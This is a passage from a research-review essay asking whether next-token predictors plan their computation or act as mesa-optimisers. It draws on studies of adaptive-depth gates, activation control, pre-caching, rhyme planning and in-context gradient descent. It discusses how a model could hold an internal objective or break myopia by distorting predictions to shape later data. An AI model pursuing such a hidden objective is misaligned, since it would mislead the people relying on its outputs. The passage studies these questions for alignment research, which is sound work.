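Zhu and colleagues train the gate in two stages. In the first, it learns together with the rest of the model, and its probabilities determine how much the loss at each loop counts. Left alone, this would push the gate towards always using the last loop, because later loops predict better, receive more weight and so improve further. An added term rewards the gate for spreading its probabilities out. In the second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and measure how much each loop actually reduced the loss on each token. From this reduction I they calculate a target for the probability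 of continuing:

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The target is 0.90 for a loop that lowers the loss by 0.05 nats and 0.44 for one that doesn't lower it at all, so training pushes the gate to continue after useful loops much more strongly than it pushes the gate to stop after useless ones.

Skipping loops saves time only with further engineering. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, points out that Ouro's released code runs all four loops and then chooses which loop's output to use, so the gate saves no computation. A processor is efficient when it handles many texts in one batch, but tokens that need different numbers of loops cannot share an ordinary pass. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, solved this by forming a new batch between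 loops, with other tokens replacing those that have finished. On a single H100 processor, with stopping decisions recorded in advance, the smaller Ouro model produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as it did with all four loops.

Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) found in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* that the same model answered 82.4 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly with an average of 2.53 loops, and 84.0 per cent with four.

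### When scoring options amounts to search

A Mixture-of-Depths router scores a set of candidates and keeps the best, which is rather like a search. But it doesn't seem to contain a representation of an objective, which the 2019 definition of an optimiser also requires. It computes each score by applying fixed weights, which training set to lower the loss, to the numbers at a token's position. Nothing in the router works out how the prediction would change if the token skipped the layer. If someone damaged the layer so that it no longer helped with names, the router would keep sending names through it until more training changed the weights.

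Ouro's gate is harder to classify. Its second stage of training teaches it to predict whether another loop will reduce the loss by more than 0.005 nats, which is close to estimating the value of a computation. The trainers can measure this reduction because they know the correct token, but the gate must estimate it from the model's intermediate results. The gate therefore compares the expected benefit of another loop with the minimum needed to justify it, but it considers only one computation, looks one loop ahead and uses a single linear layer. If this counts as planning, it is much easier to accept that competent predictors plan, but we then learn very little about what they might do by calling them mesa-optimisers.

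The performance of much simpler rules also suggests that planning isn't needed here. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with rules such as stopping once the model is confident enough or once its intermediate results stop changing. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, although many differences were small.

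They also trained small looped models on modular arithmetic. In one kind, each loop had a fixed weight in the loss and the model learned no stopping rule. When the researchers stopped it based on its confidence, it reached 95 per cent accuracy with an average of 1.38 loops. A model that learned a simple gate during training needed 2.80. Gates fitted afterwards to the first kind of model worked well, so the gate itself was not the main problem. Training the gate together with the rest of the model had apparently made the early loops less useful.

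Pagadala trained a separate probe to predict when Ouro's answer to a multiple-choice question would no longer change. The probe saved almost exactly as much computation as an untrained rule that stops when the answer probabilities barely move from one loop to the next. The difference was 0.00125 of the four-loop budget (95 per cent interval −0.0041 to 0.0065). The untrained rule responds to the current state without estimating what another loop would achieve.

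Learned rules can fail on unfamiliar material, which is where planning should have an advantage. Pagadala's probe was supposed to lose no more than one percentage point of accuracy, but it lost 3.26 points on questions about social situations, which were not used to develop it. Ouro's own gate stayed within the limit. This fits the idea that estimating the benefit of a computation generalises better than recognising familiar patterns. However, the probe and the gate differ in many other ways, and the probe stayed within the limit on a second unfamiliar benchmark.

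### Controlling activations on request

To plan its internal actions, a network would have to influence its own later processing in ways it could predict. Several research groups have looked for something like this ability by asking language models to change their own activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Li, Xiong and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, a method in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. They showed Llama and Qwen models up to 256 sentences, each labelled according to the model's activations along one chosen direction. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would get a particular label, or shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence the researchers supplied.

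The models predicted labels better as they saw more examples. They did best when the direction had a clear meaning, such as the difference between moral and immoral acts, or accounted for much of the variation in their activations. They could also shift their activations, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, and close to zero in the early layers.

Success at the writing task doesn't show that a model can control its activations, because it can notice that one label goes with kind acts and write about another kind act. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models no examples and had them repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only a score as feedback. In the middle layer, the measure of positive sentiment rose whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Across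 four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations more thoroughly. It used 42 measures of activation, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text, and scaled each so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range for ordinary sentences. When models wrote their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so their success did not depend on special access to their own activations.

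With the sentence fixed, seven of the ten models that Baldelli and colleagues tested showed no control over the score. In the other three, scores differed by at most 2 points between requests for a higher score and requests for a lower one. The difference was consistent, so some models do have a little control, but it was about a tenth as large as when the models could choose their words.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The models' activations represented the word more strongly when they were told to think about it, but the representation was above baseline in both cases. All the models tested showed this, and promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. Attention might be enough to produce these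 effects, because the word is already in the prompt and the instruction could change how strongly later positions draw on it. Lindsey accepts that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialised.

To test whether models can monitor their own activations, Lindsey also added the pattern for a concept to those activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the change and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models, which could tell that something was unusual even when they could not reliably name the concept. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), changing a hidden state while keeping the text the same changed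 what models reported about their own beliefs.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to a pure predictor. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that the ability to detect injected concepts comes from post-training, not pre-training. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that even post-trained reasoning models have trouble using information about their own processing to monitor or control it.

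A model might also manage its computation well without being able to do so on request. Ouro's gate sets the number of loops without any instruction in the prompt, and the model need not be able to describe what it is doing. The experiments therefore count against the idea that present models can deliberately and flexibly direct their own processing, but they are weak evidence about specialised mechanisms that training has built to allocate computation.

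### Capacity spent on wording and formatting

Hubinger and colleagues warn that log loss rewards predicting trivial details, and this holds whether a network rations its resources by rules or by planning. The size of the reward depends on how often a detail comes up and how much predicting it lowers the loss.

Suppose an author chooses between "large" and "big" once in every hundred tokens, and writes "large" 80 per cent of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69 nats on that choice. Learning the author's habit reduces this to 0.50, which lowers the average loss over the whole text by 0.0019 nats per token. Suppose also that following the author's argument would reduce the loss by 3 nats on the word that reveals the conclusion, but such a word appears only once in 5,000 tokens. That lowers the average loss by 0.0006 nats per token, so learning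 the author's choice of synonym reduces log loss about three times as much as following the argument.

Hubinger and colleagues reply that such gains soon run out. This holds for the synonym, because once the model has learned the author's habit, more capacity can't remove the remaining 0.50 nats and is better used on the argument. A token can therefore have a high loss without attracting more capacity. The reply is less convincing for a small model, which may run out of capacity before it learns the argument. There are also many authors, each with their own habits. If the usefulness of learning these habits falls off gradually, as the power law in the quantization model would suggest, some of them will still compete for capacity with rare but important skills, even in a large model.

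Their other reply, that a prompt can settle the format and tone, works for only some resources. Parameters that store facts about punctuation remain occupied whatever the prompt contains, but attention and layers can be used differently on each input. In a model like Ouro, a prompt that made the formatting obvious could let the gate stop early on formatting tokens. This would save time, but harder tokens would still get at most four loops. In a Mixture-of-Depths model, tokens compete for a fixed number of places at a layer, so places that formatting tokens no longer need can go to harder ones.

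## Language models that prepare for words they have not yet reached

Routers and exit gates determine how much computation a token gets for its own prediction. Later positions in a transformer can also use that computation, so a model could use some of its capacity to prepare for words it has not yet reached. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether training produces such preparation, or whether later words merely benefit from computation that the current prediction required anyway.

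### How later losses shape earlier computation

Training lowers the sum of the losses at all positions in a text. Imagine that each position i had its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ. The loss ℓⱼ at position j would depend on the copies at every position up to j, since position j reads results from all of them. The gradient of the total loss would then be

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

A real transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training adds up all these terms and makes one adjustment. In a text with three predictions, three of the six terms link a position to its own loss. The other three link position 1 to the losses at positions 2 and 3, and position 2 to the loss at position 3. These cross terms push earlier positions to compute things that are useful only at later ones.

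Wu and colleagues use the term "pre-caching" for when a model computes and stores a feature that is irrelevant to the present prediction but may help a future one. When a model reads an invoice, for example, a running total does not help it predict the name of the next item but will help it predict the sum due. Under the alternative explanation, called "breadcrumbs", the features most useful for the present prediction are also the most useful for later ones. Recognising that the document is an invoice helps with the next word and with nearly every word after it, so the model would learn to recognise it even if training ignored the later losses.

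Myopic training separates the two explanations by deleting the cross terms, so the losses at later positions no longer influence what earlier positions compute, though later positions can still read the results. The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss a myopic model can reach and the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. A large gap means pre-caching is valuable for that network and that kind of data, while a gap close to zero means breadcrumbs are enough. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the cross terms converges to a myopic model, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which large networks don't have. In practice, they estimate the gap by training the same network with and without the cross terms.

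### A calculation that is useful only later

Their clearest result comes from an artificial task. At each of 64 positions, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and a flag zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

When the flag is 0, the answer is the current number. When it is 1, the answer is a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers. The answer at position n never depends on sin(10xₙ). But if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, a later position can add up ten of those values in the second layer. Without that preparation, the later position must compute a complicated function of ten numbers in a single layer.

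The ordinary model learned the efficient method. At p = 0.1, it had a normalised loss of 0.016, compared with 0.97 for the myopic model. This loss is a measure of numerical error divided by p, and a model that answered zero whenever the task called for the sum would score 1.26. At p = 0.01, the losses were still 0.096 and 1.10, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that no later position will use a given sine. Wu and colleagues also fitted linear probes, which are simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's intermediate results. In the ordinary models, the probes could read sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer. Linear probes could not have derived it from the input, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) are almost uncorrelated.

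This shows that gradient descent can train a model to do preparatory computation that doesn't help its current prediction. It doesn't show that training will sacrifice much accuracy on the current prediction for that preparation, because the first layer has almost nothing else to do in this task. Copying the current number is easy, and the sum can't begin until the sines are ready. A model trained on natural language has less spare capacity.

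### The myopia gap in natural language

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 nats and the myopic version 3.40. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 per cent of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs alone. It did slightly better than the ordinary model near the start of a text, where there is little earlier work to draw on, but fell behind as the text went on.

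A small gap shows that a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model might still pre-cache a lot. To check this, the researchers froze the ordinary GPT-2 and trained a second network to predict only the next token, using the frozen model's results for earlier positions. The second network's loss was 3.26, so preparing for later words raised the ordinary model's loss on the next word by only about 0.02 nats per token.

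They then used both methods to fine-tune the Pythia models, which have from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. Fine-tuning started from published checkpoints produced by ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some of any pre-caching already learned. If they did, the measured gap is too small.

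*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* repeats the comparison with much smaller models, trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, which is surprising if pre-caching matters more in larger models. The two studies used different texts, and their methods also differed. In the 2024 experiments, later losses could still adjust the weights that convert a position's results into the form attention reads. The 2026 experiments blocked that signal too, so later losses couldn't train what each position passes on. Some of the 0.76 may therefore come from poorly trained attention instead of missing pre-caching.

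The 2026 paper also offers another explanation for features that don't help the immediate prediction, which it calls circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, a feature that helps the immediate prediction in one place will also appear in places where it doesn't. For a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, the paper estimates how much circuit sharing and pre-caching contributed to the network learning to represent squares that did not affect the next legal moves. The estimated contribution of circuit sharing was between 2.9 and 9.9 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. So a feature that doesn't help predict the next token did not necessarily develop to help predict a later one.

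The same researchers removed features one at a time from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. Features that mattered unusually much for later tokens often had to do with code or other formal structure. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the model's intermediate results. The map relied less on those features than on ones that helped with the next token, which the researchers take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But this evidence applies mainly to information that directly reveals a coming word. A count of open brackets could be useful later without helping much to predict any particular token five places ahead.

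### Giving prediction and preparation separate places

If present and future predictions compete for the same intermediate results, separating them should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this by inserting an extra slot after every token. The original position stores results for later use, and the extra slot predicts the next token. Later positions can read an extra slot's results for 64 steps, and then the model discards them.

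The change lowered the loss at every size Monea and colleagues tried, by 0.042 nats with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 with 1.68 billion. At the largest size, an ordinary transformer needed 2.6 times as many training tokens to match it. But the extra slot also gives the model more computation. To account for this, they trained a control version that had the extra slot but used it for both jobs. At the largest size, the control's loss was 0.048 nats lower than an ordinary transformer's, which leaves 0.020 for the separation itself.

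That remainder was between 0.019 and 0.021 nats at all five sizes. Monea and colleagues emphasise that their design's advantage grows with scale, but on this measure the growth comes from the extra computation. The figure is close to the 0.02 nats that GPT-2 lost on present predictions, though the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing. On four other collections of text, the benefit of separation was larger, about 0.05 to 0.10 nats. Competition between present and future predictions therefore seems real but modest, at least in models with fewer than two billion parameters.

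### A rhyme word before the line begins

Average losses cannot show what a model prepares. Rhyming couplets are useful for studying this because the first line restricts a word that comes much later but leaves the words in between fairly free. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features that often correspond to a recognisable word or idea. This let them trace which features contributed to an output, then test the trace by altering those features in the original model.

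Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before Claude began the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and then picking a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

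To test whether these features affected the line, the researchers suppressed them and added a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. This changed which word the model was likely to end the line with. The same change at other tokens had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. In an example retold in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), suppressing "rabbit" changed the whole line to "His hunger was a powerful habit".

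Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their substitute network lacked features for some of the words. They present the case as proof that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. They also say their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Three studies of open models

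In 2026, three studies looked for the same mechanism in models that anyone can download. They agree on much of the behaviour but reach different conclusions about planning.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call something planning only if it involves both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a model's internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. If a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and this representation later causes it to produce "Austin", that is forward planning. It is also backward planning only if the representation helps to produce the "is" in between, but almost any sentence beginning that way would continue with "is".

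Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion did better, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun where a model had succeeded, it became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default.

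Hanna and Ameisen found similar features in sentences about how many dogs are left, where the model must choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. They use this to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and so has nothing to plan, since "is 1" is hardly a unit. In both cases, though, the plan reaches only one word ahead.

With couplets, by contrast, the largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time but mostly did so without planning the line. Features that mark the approaching end of a line became active partway through the second line and made the model attend back to the end of the first, where it picked up the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning. The words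 leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features for a specific word that seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information that is present in a model from information the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the newline, and in the larger models they were clearly more accurate there than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

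Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They ran the model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the intermediate results at one token from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at the best layer produced the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). When they patched every layer at the newline, the rate was 67 per cent in that model and at most 7 per cent in the other 13. Patching the last word of the first line instead changed the rhyme in most of the others. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 76 per cent at the last word and 1 per cent at the newline.

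In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Patching only the path through those five gave a rate of 57 per cent, nearly as high as patching everything at the newline. These rates come from five pairs of prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be noise.

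Maar and colleagues studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in, say, "-ing" words and lines ending in "-ight" words. Adding this difference at the end of a first line steered the second line towards "-ight". Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with what Ma and Rui found by patching.

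Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete the rest. If the model had originally been rhyming with "brick", it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than chance. All the models restored the right rhyme family more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as well as ordinary lines led to the original one.

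### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | Where the intervention acts | What would show planning of the line | Models that showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | New wording makes the new rhyme easier, with steering still on | None clearly, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Ma and Rui | Everything at the newline | The final word changes to the other rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only, of 14 |
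| Maar and colleagues | Whichever of the last word and the newline works better | The wording brings back the rhyme without the first line | All 23, more weakly in small models |

Much of the disagreement is over how to interpret the effect of changing the model's representation at the last word of the first line. Making the representation of "fright" resemble "fear" is close to changing the word itself. A model that did not compute the rhyme until the end of the second line would then retrieve "fear" and rhyme with it. Maar and colleagues count a successful change at the last word as evidence of forward planning, while Ma and Rui treat the same kind of result as the model conditioning on an earlier word. Ma and Rui's newline test is stricter because the original rhyme word is still there for the model to look up.

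The newline test may be too strict. A model that fails it doesn't depend on a plan stored at that token, but a plan could still form later, as the features for "in the night" suggest. Ma and Rui also found no effect at the first few words of the second line, but they didn't look further along it. They measured only the final rhyme, so their test alone doesn't establish backward planning, even in Gemma-3-27B.

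The two tests of wording differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed each line. This push was so strong that better wording could make little difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving the remaining words as the only clue, so their test could detect even a little preparation. But it does not show when the preparation happened. A model would pass even if it retrieved the rhyme three words before the end and then chose a phrase to fit it. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry most of the steering effect influence the output mainly towards the end of the line.

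A similar difference explains the results on articles. Hanna and Ameisen measured how often a model got "an" right without help, and only their largest model did so reliably. Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different answer to a question, and the proportions of "a" and "an" moved in the right direction in all 23 models. A weak tendency is enough to pass the second test but not the first.

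The results suggest that most of these open models retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they need it and adjust a few words before the end. Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme to the newline and relies on it there. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the best evidence of a specific word shaping a whole line, but only in a few examples. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward and backward planning both improve with size, so more capable models may well plan further ahead.

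### Planning content and planning computation

A model plans content when it selects something the text will say later and chooses earlier words to suit it. It plans computation when it chooses what to work out next by comparing how much each option would help. A model can do either without the other. It could select "rabbit" at the newline while running exactly the same layers and attention heads for every poem. Another model could choose between rereading a contract's definitions and adding up its prices without representing any word beyond the next one. The argument that competent predictors must plan to manage their resources is about planning computation.

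In the sine task, the network prepares in advance without choosing to. It computes the sine at every position, including those where the result is never used. It has little alternative, because the flags are random and nothing at position n indicates whether a later flag will require the sum. Gradient descent fixed this allocation for all inputs during training. The myopia gaps for GPT-2 and Pythia measure how much preparation helps on average. They do not show whether a model prepares differently for different texts, let alone whether it compares ways of preparing.

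The experiments on Claude and on Qwen-3's choice of articles concern the content of the text. A representation of "rabbit" or "accountant" affects the words that come before that word, which is planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. It may not be planning in the stronger sense of comparing the expected results of several options. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, so Claude had more than one candidate, but the interventions do not show that it estimated how good a line each would make. The sound of the first line and the mention of a carrot could simply have activated "rabbit" more strongly.

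Two of the rhyme mechanisms do control computation. In Qwen-3, the features that mark the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the rhyme roughly when it becomes useful. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads move the rhyme to a place from which later positions read it. Both mechanisms respond to the input, but they look like learned rules in which a cue triggers a particular operation. Neither study found any sign that the model had estimated that operation's benefit or considered another.

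So the rhyme experiments give little support to the claim that predictors plan their own computation. They are more relevant to Hubinger and colleagues' other claim, that predicting people takes some optimisation. A poet may choose the rhyme first and then write the line to fit it, and a good predictor of poets would need to represent that choice.

### Preparation and myopia when the text is fixed

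By the standard of Wu and colleagues, a model that pre-caches is not myopic, because it uses computation at one position to benefit another. But a system is still a predictor as long as its outputs never depart from its best estimate for the sake of a later gain. Pre-caching can make a prediction worse, but that prediction can still be the model's best estimate.

Suppose a model keeps a running total of an invoice, and this displaces some other feature. The loss on the present word rises by 0.02 nats, but the loss on each of two later words falls by 0.05. Total loss falls by 0.08 nats, so training favours keeping the running total. As in Oesterheld's Fibonacci example, the present prediction is less accurate than it might have been, but it is still the best estimate the model can make from what it has computed. Preparation therefore doesn't breach output myopia when the data is fixed. A model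 would breach it by making one prediction less accurate in order to change the data that follows, which is possible only if its predictions can influence that data.

The rhyme experiments seem harder to reconcile with myopia, since the model chooses earlier words to suit a later one. But a perfectly myopic predictor of poetry would do much the same. If r is the rhyme word that the poet has in mind, the probability of the next word w is

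p(w) = Σᵣ p(r) · p(w | r)

Suppose the poet plans to end the line with "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4. Suppose also that "like" follows "His hunger was" in half of the lines that end in "rabbit" and a tenth of those that end in "habit". The model should then give "like" a probability of 0.34. If researchers suppress "rabbit", that probability falls to 0.1, and the model will probably write a different line. The intervention would show backward planning, but the model would only be using the poet's likely plan to predict the poet's next word.

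On this account, the features for the rhyme word are breadcrumbs from the middle of the line onwards, because they help the model predict the next word. At the newline they may be pre-caching, since the first word of the second line often depends very little on that line's last word. None of the rhyme studies trained a model myopically to see whether these features would still appear.

Researchers would have to compare the model's probabilities with what poets write to find a real departure from prediction. Suppose poets write "like" only 34 per cent of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5 because lines that end in "rabbit" are easier to complete. The model would then be choosing a word because it makes the rest of the line easier to complete. Researchers cannot distinguish this from accurate prediction by changing features and watching the output.

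The distinction matters more for chat models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, because post-training that rewards whole replies could favour lines that are easy to finish. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their planning measures than base models, although the base models showed the effects too. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the right article even when the model predicts the wrong one. They expect more pressure when a model learns by reinforcement from its own text. If it writes "a", the article stays in the text and "accountant" no longer fits.

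## Networks that run an optimisation or a search internally

A mesa-optimiser searches over options using an objective of its own, and the rhyme studies don't show a language model doing this. Smaller networks are better candidates, because researchers know what good solutions to their tasks look like and can check whether the networks compute them. The candidates are transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence of numbers, a chess network trained to predict which moves a tree search would prefer, and a network trained with reward to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The Sokoban network isn't a predictor, but it is a useful contrast because it can act in ways that give it more time to compute.

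### Least squares inside a forward pass

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) explained how this works in transformers trained on regression problems, whose layers carried out steps of gradient descent on the examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues then asked whether ordinary training to predict the next item would produce the same mechanism, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023).

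In the simplest task, each item is a list of numbers, and the next item is that list multiplied by a matrix W, plus a little noise. Every sequence has a new random W, so a network cannot store it in its parameters and has to estimate it from the items so far. The training loss is the squared error of each prediction, which amounts to log loss for a predictor whose uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width.

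A natural way to estimate W is to fit a small linear model Φ to the transitions already seen. After items s₁ to sₜ, its loss is

L(Φ) = ½ Σⱼ ‖sⱼ₊₁ − Φsⱼ‖²

where j runs from 1 to t − 1. A single gradient step of size η from a starting model Φ₀ gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σⱼ (sⱼ₊₁ − Φ₀sⱼ) sⱼᵀ

The network doesn't have to write Φ₁ down. It needs only the prediction that Φ₁ makes from the current item:

Φ₁sₜ = Φ₀sₜ + η Σⱼ (sⱼ₊₁ − Φ₀sⱼ)(sⱼ · sₜ)

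This adds the starting model's past errors to its prediction, weighting each error by how similar that earlier item was to the current one. One layer of attention can compute this sum, at least in a simplified "linear" form whose weights need not add up to one. The dot product of the query and a key gives the weight, sⱼ · sₜ, and the value at that key's position is the error.

On the sequence 1, 2, 4, where each item is a single number, a starting model that always predicts 0 has past errors of 2 and 4. The current item is 4, so the weights on those errors are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the weighted sum is 2 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 40. With a step size η of 0.2, the prediction is 8, which continues the doubling, but with η at 0.1 it is only 4. Training sets one step size for all sequences, so a single step will usually miss the best fit, and a deeper network can do better by taking more steps.

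The inner loss differs from the training loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the error on items still to come, averaged over many sequences, while the inner step adjusts Φ to lower the error on transitions already in the context. Fitting the past helps predict the next item because the same W produced both. With Gaussian noise, the Φ with the least squared error on the past is the maximum-likelihood estimate of W. If the inner loss also penalises large values in Φ, minimising it gives the most probable W under a Gaussian prior. Training therefore favours a network that fits the past in this way.

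A trained network with one linear attention layer did almost exactly what the derivation describes. Its weights had the required pattern, and von Oswald and colleagues reproduced its outputs perfectly after also fitting the step size and the starting model. In deeper linear networks, replacing the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 numbers changed the results little.

The evidence from standard transformers is less direct. Their first layer learned to copy each item to the next position, which gives later layers the pairs they need. Networks with three and seven layers had almost the same errors as three and seven steps of an improved gradient method that also rescales the inputs. But different algorithms can produce similar errors, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order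 method, which takes account of the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Such a network would still be minimising squared error on its context, so the disagreement is only about which method it uses.

The inner objective can also differ from the task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformers regression problems as a list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where each answer y depends on the input x just before it, but each new input is unrelated to the previous answer. The networks fitted every neighbouring pair anyway, so ten examples gave them ten real associations and nine spurious ones. As they saw more examples, their error rose briefly and then fell, but it stayed higher than it needed to be. Fitting every neighbouring pair had been right for all the training sequences, and the networks continued to do it where it was wrong. This is the same kind of failure as in the maze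 with red doors, though a harmless one. Fine-tuning a separator token to put between examples helped considerably.

### The dispute over real language models

Sequences from a linear system are much simpler than text, and von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimisation. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the account doesn't carry over to models trained on natural text. Much of their argument concerns the 2022 construction and similar ones, which were supported by experiments that trained transformers only on the kind of problem used to test them. The 2023 experiments by von Oswald and colleagues partly avoid this objection because they used ordinary next-item prediction, but every training sequence still came from one narrow family.

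Shen and colleagues point out that the hand-built weights would make more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices zero, whereas those matrices are far denser in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In another model, GPT-J, the parameters kept changing during a stretch of training when its in-context learning hardly changed, so the ability does not depend on one special set of weights. Neither observation is decisive, because a model could do the same calculation in rotated coordinates, where the zeros would disappear, and many different sets of weights could implement it.

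Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. A gradient step on a whole batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied with the order. This rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and full-batch gradient descent, but not optimisation in general, because a method that takes examples one at a time can depend on their order. They also found that fine-tuning language models on examples changed the output distribution differently from putting the same examples in the prompt. However, a model could fit a small temporary model in its activations without imitating the fine-tuning of its own parameters.

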